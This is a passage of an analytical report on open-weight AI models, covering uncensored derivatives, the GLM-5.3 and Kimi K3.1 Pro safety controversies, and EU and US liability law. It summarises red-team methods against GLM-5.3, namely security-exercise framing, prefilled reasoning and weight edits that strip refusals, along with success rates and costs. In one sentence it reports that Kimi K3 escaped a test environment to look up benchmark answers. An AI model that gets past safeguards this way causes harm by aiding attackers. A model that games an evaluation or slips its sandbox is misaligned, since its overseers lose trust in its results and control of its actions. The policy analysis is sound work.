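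People who build applications seem to care more about convenience. About 30% of the applications that 10a Labs found used a single family of uncensored models, mostly because Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, offers that family by default. New applications also began to multiply before Heretic appeared, at about the time Ollama's collection matured.

### Strict by default, easy to change

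Safeguards that are easy to remove may even help a developer that wants to be strict. If Fern refuses too much, the people who mind can switch to an uncensored version and still be using Fernhill's model family. Fernhill can then train Fern to be very cautious for everybody else without losing adoption.

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models fit this. They had the lowest scores in the Nous test, yet the larger one was getting more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI's fame must have helped, and nobody knows how many people would have downloaded a less strict version, but strictness did not prevent the model from becoming popular.

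Strict defaults do not make a model harder to uncensor. In Sokhansanj's tests, the unmodified Qwen models complied with fewer unsafe prompts than the unmodified Llama, but some uncensored Qwen models were among the most compliant models tested.

With durable safeguards, a fine-tuner who ran into a silly refusal could no longer fix it, so over-refusal would cost Fernhill more. How much more depends on who leaves. Suppose Fern's derivatives bring Fernhill $100 million of business and, as before, safeguards cost $10 million and prevent $50 million of reputational loss across everyone who gets blamed.

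| Custom that Fernhill loses | K | Attribution share Fernhill needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 20% |
| 3%, if only people who want uncensored models leave | $3 million | 26% |
| 20%, if many ordinary fine-tuners leave too | $20 million | 60% |
| 40% | $40 million | 100% |

Even the 3% is probably too high, because people who want uncensored models bring in less money than most. About 41% of the models in the 10a Labs count have between three and eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card, and someone who runs Fern at home pays Fernhill nothing. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large service that sells access to models from many developers.

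Ordinary fine-tuners matter much more. The freelancer who made NightOwl wanted a warmer chatbot and did not object to Fern's advice about pharmacists. If durable safeguards made Fern hard to retrain, or made it worse at other tasks, as TAR did to Llama 3, the freelancer would start from another model. Fernhill would do better to make only a few narrow safeguards durable, such as those against biological weapons, and leave fine-tuners free to change how Fern talks about murder in a novel.

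## How have open-weight developers responded to misuse of their models?

In the summer of 2026, open-weight models became good at hacking, and government institutes tested several of them within weeks of release. Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and Moonshot, then took unusual precautions with their next models. The developers were responding more to feared misuse than to actual harm, since most of the critics had run tests and could not identify a victim. Even so, these precautions are the best evidence so far of what criticism can get a base developer to do.

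### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. A week later, Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could trick the model into helping with attacks, sometimes just by claiming that they wanted to protect their own company. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. The article warned of a threat but did not document damage, and a security consultant told Axios that much of the AI-written attack code in real use wasn't very good.

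On 8 July, CAISI, the US government's testing body, published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It found that the model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used a publicly known trick. But the model refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to break in, when testers stated no bad purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, but seemed harder to trick than the other Chinese open models CAISI had tested.

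CAISI's comparison with American models was uneven because it ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, without any filters that Z.ai puts around its online service, but ran the American models with their filters on. This is a fair test of what a user can get, but it doesn't show that Z.ai trained its model less carefully. CAISI did not test any version of the model with its refusals removed. It noted that people can remove them, and that its results were therefore a lower bound on how easy misuse would be.

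This criticism was about the model as Z.ai had released it. Z.ai could have addressed some of it with more refusal training, though that might have annoyed customers who test their own systems for flaws.

### The two-week delay

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks to finish its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying the release of weights for safety reasons, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters.

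Z.ai said it would screen risky requests, monitor the model's work, and train the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training is stored in the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people would modify or use the model after release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

The delay may have done more good by giving defenders time. Selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 first, and Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. It said its models had already found more than 2,400, including some in the Linux kernel. Two weeks is still very short, because developers have to write each fix and users have to install it.

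In July, CAISI objected that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 would help anyone build an exploit. Z.ai then announced GLM-5.3, which it had deliberately trained to find flaws. By Z.ai's own figures, the score on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3. The two announcements were only five weeks apart, so most of GLM-5.3's training was probably complete or well under way by July.

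In its model card for GLM-5.3, Z.ai attributes the improvement to scaling up the later stages of training and admits that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". The card gives results for sixteen benchmarks, of which three measure hacking ability and none measures refusals. It doesn't include the findings of the two-week review, so readers cannot tell whether the review changed the weights.

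### Anthropic's report

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that altered versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of the weights' release. The harshest criticism of Z.ai came a month later, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse" and that attackers could bypass its existing safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

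That range covers three methods, which the researchers tried 50 times per variant in a simulated world. Vonk gives the separate results. The last column below is an assessment of what Z.ai could have done.

| Method | GLM-5.3 complied | Same method on Claude, Anthropic's model | Would more safety training help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model that the attack is a security exercise | 64% | Claude refused | Probably |
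| Write the start of the model's reasoning for it, as if it had already agreed | 92% | Anthropic's service does not allow this | Perhaps |
| Edit the weights to remove refusals | 100% | Nobody outside Anthropic has the weights | Only if the training resisted tampering |

Editing the weights took about 2,200 GPU hours and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The edit reduced the model's refusal rate on clearly harmful requests from more than 90% to between 2% and 12%, without making it worse at science questions.

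Anthropic competes with Z.ai, keeps its own weights private, charges more, and benefits if customers or governments decide that open models are dangerous. Vonk also points out that the report does not mention the two-week delay. But the report's claims about the model's ability fit other people's tests. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI safety institute found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). jyn.dev's *a year to fix security* notes Anthropic's financial motive but agrees with the warning.

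Anthropic's findings about safeguards have less independent support. The closest comes from work on GLM-5.2, including *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open models.

Of the three figures, the 64% is the fairest criticism of Z.ai. A model that stops refusing when a user mentions an exercise has weak safety training, and Claude shows that a developer can do better. The 100% is very weak evidence about Z.ai in particular, because anyone can remove the refusals of any prominent open model.

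### Whose failure is a stripped model?

Anthropic's range for how often people could evade GLM-5.3's safeguards included a 100% figure from a version whose refusals its own staff had removed. Anthropic thus counted the removal as a failure of the model's safeguards. In the headline of *Anthropic alerta de las medidas de seguridad del modelo chino GLM-5.3* (2026), Europa Press told Spanish readers that people could evade the Chinese model's security measures up to 100% of the time. The headline did not mention that Anthropic had altered the version behind this figure, and in effect Z.ai was blamed for the results of Anthropic's fine-tuning.

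In the GPT-J cases, by contrast, critics blamed whoever had modified the model and hardly noticed EleutherAI. But other critics in 2026 assigned blame differently. CAISI left stripped versions out of its tests. In a November article about the altered GLM and Kimi models on Hugging Face, Stokel-Walker mainly criticized the site. Vonk thinks responsibility lies with whoever publishes, but finds it unclear here because the person who strips a model and posts it is "a third party answerable to no one". AISI mostly treats the problem as a consequence of publishing weights at all.

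So the attribution share for hacking has probably risen, at least among professional model testers. Testers also don't have to trace a derivative back to its source. A tester who downloads Fern and removes its safeguards already knows where the model came from and can name Fernhill in the report.

A developer can be criticised before a derivative of its model has hurt anyone. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, reports that the AI writer Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. He has a point, although a month is not long and attackers seldom announce which model they used.

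If every open model gets 100% on the third test, this kind of blame doesn't reward a developer for improving its model's refusals. The developer can do better on the test only by making the refusals resist tampering, which nobody yet knows how to do well, by keeping the weights private, or by publishing a model that is less capable of dangerous tasks even without its refusals, as Moonshot tried to do.

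### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot had been under pressure since July, when the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also accused it of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In August, its Kimi K3 model escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. These complaints concerned Moonshot's own conduct or the model it released, not derivatives of that model.

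K3 was weaker at hacking than the strongest closed models. American and British government testers examined it in July, and CAISI reported an ExploitBench score of 32%, higher than GLM-5.2's. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that in the same tests K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of 41 tasks. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20 tasks.

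When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, it said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and from the simulated exercises used in reinforcement learning, while keeping general coding skills. It also trained a similar version without these cuts and tested both on finding and exploiting software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results, which are all Moonshot's own.

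| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The score rose by 47.7 percentage points from one model to the next. It would have risen by 57.2 without the cuts, so they prevented about a sixth of the increase. Much of the remaining ability presumably comes from programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

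Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). If that means the frontier for open models, the cuts were about as large as they needed to be, because they put K3.1 Pro just below DeepSeek's model instead of just above it. The cuts do little to protect potential victims, since an attacker who wants the extra capability can download DeepSeek's model. Like the standard in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, Moonshot's standard also loosens whenever a competitor publishes a more dangerous model.

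Still, Moonshot did more than Z.ai in one important respect, by leaving some knowledge out of K3.1 Pro. Refusals can be removed, as they were from the "unrestricted" K3.1 that Stokel-Walker found on Hugging Face in November, but removing them does not add the missing knowledge. Someone who removes them from K3.1 Pro therefore gets a model that solves 81% of the tasks, not 90.5%.

Further training might restore the hacking ability missing from K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model is built on the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot's cuts could not have removed whatever the base had already learned about hacking from its original training text. This is a weaker precaution than filtering the data from the start, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology. Moonshot's uncut version also shows that the base can reach 90.5% with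 the right exercises. Nobody outside the company could check any of this before the weights were released, and it is unknown how much data and computing a fine-tuner would need to restore the missing ability. K3.1 Pro has nearly three trillion parameters, which is too many to fine-tune on a laptop.

### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral

DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks in AISI's tests, mainly ones that involved working out how a finished program works, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. DeepSeek had already acknowledged in its R1 research paper, published in Nature in September 2025, that further fine-tuning could undo a public model's protections. The Nature version also included a safety evaluation that the January version had lacked. It reported better safety when R1 ran behind a separate filter, but this helps only if a deployer like Tandem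 chooses to use one.

Alibaba's Qwen team took a similar approach that month by publishing Qwen3Guard, a set of free models that screen prompts and replies. Nothing suggests it was responding to criticism over any particular derivative. Alibaba did not reply when the researchers studying sexual deepfakes wrote to it about its Wan video models.

The main criticism of Mistral concerned unmodified models, so it could not blame a fine-tuner. In May 2025 the security firm Enkrypt AI reported that two of Mistral's Pixtral models, which accept pictures as well as text, were 60 times more likely than OpenAI's GPT-4o to produce text on the sexual exploitation of children. Enkrypt sells protection against such output, so it too had a commercial interest. Mistral said that it had zero tolerance on child safety and would examine the results.

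### Why did Z.ai and Moonshot take precautions?

Both companies gave safety as their reason, and they may have meant it. Z.ai had helped write a framework for managing the risks of open models, and it argued that volunteers and small security teams should have the same defensive tools as large companies. Sincere belief would also explain why Z.ai trained its model to hack better while Moonshot held its model back. Two firms that only wanted to placate the same governments might have been expected to act alike, although the pressure could have grown in the ten weeks between the announcements.

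Pressure from Washington could explain the timing of Moonshot's cuts, which came after three months of accusations. Axios also reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. Pressure could also explain why Moonshot chose hacking, since government institutes were testing for it. But the models' hacking abilities had also improved alarmingly, so a company acting purely on conviction might have started there too.

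About a week before K3.1 Pro came out, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. Unless Moonshot had heard about the proposal in advance, it probably came too late to cause the cuts, because Moonshot must have planned its training earlier. It certainly came too late to explain Z.ai's delay in August.

The fear of a ban is hard to separate from government pressure in general, but it makes rivals' complaints more important. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3's launch by publicly warning that open models like it would probably make cyber threats much worse. *When guardrails go wrong*, an opinion piece in favour of open models, accuses closed-model makers of lobbying harder to hamper competitors. Z.ai or Moonshot can show politicians a visible precaution, whether or not it prevents an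 attack.

The evidence that customers wanted these precautions is much weaker. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after it was attacked because stricter models had refused to help. Investors didn't seem worried either. CAISI put Z.ai's market value at $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January, and at $65 billion in mid-July, after a month of criticism of GLM-5.2. Criticism of this sort may even work as advertising. A company that delays a model because it is so good at hacking also tells programmers that the model is good at coding. Z.ai published the model's scores on the same day, next to those of Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.

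Government pressure therefore looks like the most important motive, with conviction second, but this is a guess from a few dates. Several kinds of evidence would help to settle it:

- **When the companies decided.** If Moonshot had planned its cuts before July, the White House's accusations did not cause them.
- **What they do where no government is looking.** A developer that cares about safety for its own sake would also test whether ordinary fine-tuning makes its model worse at advising people about medicines.
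- **What customers ask for.** If banks and hospitals start requiring test results for altered versions before they adopt a base model, reputation with customers will matter more than it seems to now.
- **Z.ai's share price.** At a value of $65 billion, a fall of 1% would cost shareholders $650 million, more than six times the company's revenue for 2025. If the shares fell after Anthropic's report by more than those of similar firms, that would put a figure on the reputational loss. A rise would suggest that buyers had read the report as a recommendation.

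The precautions Moonshot and Z.ai took also don't show what either company would do if a safer model were noticeably worse at its job. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a demanding test of coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so Moonshot apparently gave up little that its customers pay for. Z.ai gave up two weeks.

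## Does the law hold the base developer responsible?

Z.ai and Moonshot were probably reacting partly to what governments might do next. Existing law requires much less of a base developer. In the EU and the United States, it mostly requires paperwork, plus risk assessment for the largest models, and someone harmed by a modified model will usually find it easier to sue its seller than the base developer.

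### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is something people can use, such as an app with a model inside it. A firm that develops a general-purpose model and offers it in the EU under its own name is the model's provider, wherever the firm is based and even if it offers the model only as a download. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the provider's main duties: to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

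*Article 53* of the EU AI Act exempts models with public weights and a free and open-source licence from the two documentation duties. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps. Providers of these models must try to break their own safeguards, assess and reduce risks to the public, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft, though this last duty means little when anyone can download the weights.

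Training compute is commonly estimated as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of word fragments in the training text. If Fernhill trained Fern's 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion word fragments, it used about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is above 10²³, where the Commission normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose, but far below 10²⁵. If Fern's licence qualifies, Fernhill needs little more than a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, neither of which would have prevented the hospital admissions. These rules don't require Fernhill to test whether Fern still gives cautious answers after fine-tuning.

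Even OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b may fall below the systemic-risk threshold. Its training took 2.1 million chip-hours, which comes to about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP if every chip did 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the rated maximum in a common number format. However, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

To qualify for the exception, a developer must let people use, change and share the model without monetising it. Under a recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, uploading a model to a public repository does not in itself count as monetisation. But a licence condition added for safety, such as the security review in Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3, could make the developer lose the exception if a regulator decided that the licence was not free and open-source.

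### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not settle who is responsible for a model after somebody modifies it. The Commission's guidelines try to fill this gap by treating a fine-tuner as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. For a fine-tuner who cannot find out the original model's compute, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives thresholds of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others.

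Suppose the freelancer trained NightOwl three times over on 5,000 conversations of 1,000 word fragments each. That makes 15 million word fragments, so the training used 6 × 8 billion × 15 million = 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The threshold is a third of Fern's compute, or 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The freelancer would have to repeat the job more than 330,000 times to reach it.

| Modification | Compute used | Threshold | Does the fine-tuner become a provider? |
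|---|---|---|---|
| NightOwl (invented) | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP | No |
| Anthropic's removal of GLM-5.3's refusals | About 8 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No |
| Cursor's Composer 2 | About 3 times the base model's | A third of the base model's | Yes, if Cursor offers it in the EU |

The GLM-5.3 figures are based on the same assumed chip speed as before and the fixed threshold for systemic risk. The Composer 2 figure follows from Cursor's statement that about a quarter of the model's computing came from its base.

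The compute threshold makes sense for Cursor, which did most of the work on its model. It makes much less sense for developers who remove safeguards, because doing so takes so little compute. Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot. Even developers who cross the threshold take on few new duties, since the European Commission expects new providers to document only their changes and the data they added.

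Fernhill does not become responsible for NightOwl just because the freelancer falls below the threshold. It keeps its duties for Fern, but perhaps nobody has a provider's duties for NightOwl. The developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must also assess risks from the model's use, which could include predictable tampering. A developer outside Europe can exclude EU use, in which case a firm that builds the model into a European product becomes the provider instead. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so a court could decide any of these points differently.

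### The ban on nudification systems

One new EU rule does require safeguards. Since 2 December 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has banned AI systems that make either child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent.

A provider breaks the rule by offering a system intended for making such material. A provider also breaks it by offering a general system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards, if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it "without requiring significant technical modification". Deployers break the rule only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material.

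The recitals list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, refusal training, and filters on prompts and outputs. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Safety work can therefore keep a provider within the law even if it doesn't prevent every case, but the provider cannot skip precautions that others have shown to work.

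The ban clearly covers an app that digitally undresses people. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €1 million risks at most €70,000. Enforcement may also be patchy. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament were concerned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework.

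Whether the ban reaches a base developer depends largely on whether published weights count as a system. The AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when something else is added, such as a user interface. A company that only uploads weights can therefore argue that the ban does not apply to it, though it could not make that argument about its own online demo. The argument might fail. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not cover this ban, and the recitals mention open-source releases when discussing what a provider should do after people get round its safeguards.

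If weights do count, the image editors that undressed a woman on request in AI Forensics' tests would be hard to defend. The case against Stable Diffusion is less clear, because depicting a particular private person usually takes an adapter. A court might not consider loading a small, ready-made adapter file a "significant technical modification" if it looked at the user's effort, but it might if it looked at how much the file changes the output.

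The EU AI Act mostly doesn't cover model hubs, because somebody else normally puts the system on the market. Hugging Face supplies the computers for most Spaces, the apps hosted on its site, so a regulator could argue that it helps put them into service. The Digital Services Act is probably a better way to regulate hubs, because it can remove a host's protection from liability if the host knows about illegal content and leaves it up.

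### Product liability in the EU

The AI Act lets regulators impose fines, but the man who took sleeping pills after wine would want compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that anybody was careless. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm, and the victim need not be a customer. A woman depicted in a deepfake could in principle claim, but she would have to persuade a court that an image generator is defective even though it produced what its user requested.

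Tandem is the obvious defendant in the sleeping-pill case, since it sells the app. Gomes likewise expects this directive to make deployers of modified models liable. The freelancer probably isn't liable, because the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company, rather than the volunteer who wrote it, is liable for its defects.

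Fernhill's position is less clear. It charges nothing for Fern, but it is a business and may publish Fern to attract customers to its paid service. A court could call that commercial activity. Fernhill would then point out that anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it on the market counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. It could add that Fern gave safe advice when Fernhill released it.

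The man's lawyers could reply that the defect was there from the start, because Fern's caution disappears under ordinary fine-tuning and Fernhill published the weights so that people would fine-tune them. Manufacturers generally have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but researchers have known about this one for years. Still, I don't expect this argument to succeed in most courts.

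*(Correction: the last sentence should read: "Even so, a court would have to accept that a model can be defective because its safeguards are fragile, which would be a new idea.")*

Holding only Tandem liable could still encourage developers to make base models safer. A start-up that expects to pay damages for bad medical advice has a reason to choose a base model with safeguards that survive modification, and developers might compete to offer one. But without published tests, Tandem cannot tell which models have such safeguards.

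### American statutes and lawsuits

California came closest to making base developers legally responsible for modified versions of their models. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. The original developer would have remained responsible for a fine-tuned version unless the fine-tuner had used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million on them. The developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million of damage.

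Under that bill, someone who spent little money removing a model's refusals would not have taken over the developer's duties. Fern and most of the models behind embarrassing incidents would have been far too small for the bill to cover. Newsom objected that the bill focused on large, expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

SB 53, which California passed a year later, mainly requires disclosure. Chae and colleagues note that it uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers above the threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours. Neither law makes a developer compensate people harmed by a derivative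 of its model, and an open-weight developer may never learn of an incident on someone else's computer. The statutes therefore don't answer Senator Hassan's question to Hugging Face about each party's role in preventing misuse.

The remaining legal grounds are ordinary negligence and product law, but no American court is known to have held a base developer liable for harm done by a derivative of its open weights. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of undressing websites but not the developers of the image models.

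The nearest precedent, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, involves a private model. A mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google after her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the case proceed, including a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Google was liable. Google also had close ties to Character.AI, whereas Fernhill may not know that Tandem exists.

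### Should the base developer pay?

The argument for holding the base developer liable is that it can often prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else. Suppose Fernhill's attribution share is only 5%, and safeguards costing $10 million would prevent ten incidents. The safeguards would save Fernhill only $2.5 million in reputational damage, so it would not build them. If each incident also caused $2 million of injuries and courts made Fernhill pay half, the safeguards would save it another $10 million and become worth building.

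The freelancer and many deployers could not pay such sums. For catastrophes, Trout favours channelling liability, which means making one party pay regardless of who was at fault, because that gives an insurer a clear reason to supervise that party.

On the other hand, Fernhill cannot control what people do with Fern. Developers can publish use policies, but Chae and colleagues found that only 106 of the 500 most-downloaded models referred to one. American courts are also generally sceptical of terms that users see only as a link. A dominant developer that tried to control derivatives by contract could also face a competition case, as Google did over Android.

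Small developers might stop publishing models. One large judgment could have shut down EleutherAI, which would have removed its research models as well as the risk they posed. Gomes argues that open weights matter most in countries that cannot train their own models, and cites a finding that only 30 countries host public cloud centres with specialised AI chips. Users might also switch to models from developers their own courts cannot easily reach.

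These objections are strong against making developers pay regardless of fault. If no safeguard would have worked, such a rule could only push Fernhill to withhold Fern. That may be the right result for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but not for one that discusses sleeping pills.

A rule based on fault is easier to defend. A developer would be liable only if it had skipped a precaution that was known to work and was reasonable for a firm of its size. It would probably be liable for publishing an image editor that undresses anyone on request, but not for publishing a language model whose refusals an expert can remove, at least until somebody finds a good way to prevent their removal.

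### What recent frameworks leave open

The European Commission proposed a directive on fault-based claims over AI in 2022 but withdrew the proposal in 2025. National courts will therefore have to work out what a careful base developer should have done, without an agreed measure of tamper resistance.

Voluntary frameworks do not settle the question either. Tse and colleagues write that it is "not yet settled who bears responsibility" when people modify open-weight models for harmful purposes. They recommend that fine-tuners, hosts and deployers each set up safety processes, because the developer's processes do not carry over when someone else uses the weights. They also cite a Chinese standards committee that wants model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules and tell users what security responsibilities come with a download. These proposals do not determine who is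 liable when one of these parties fails to do its part.
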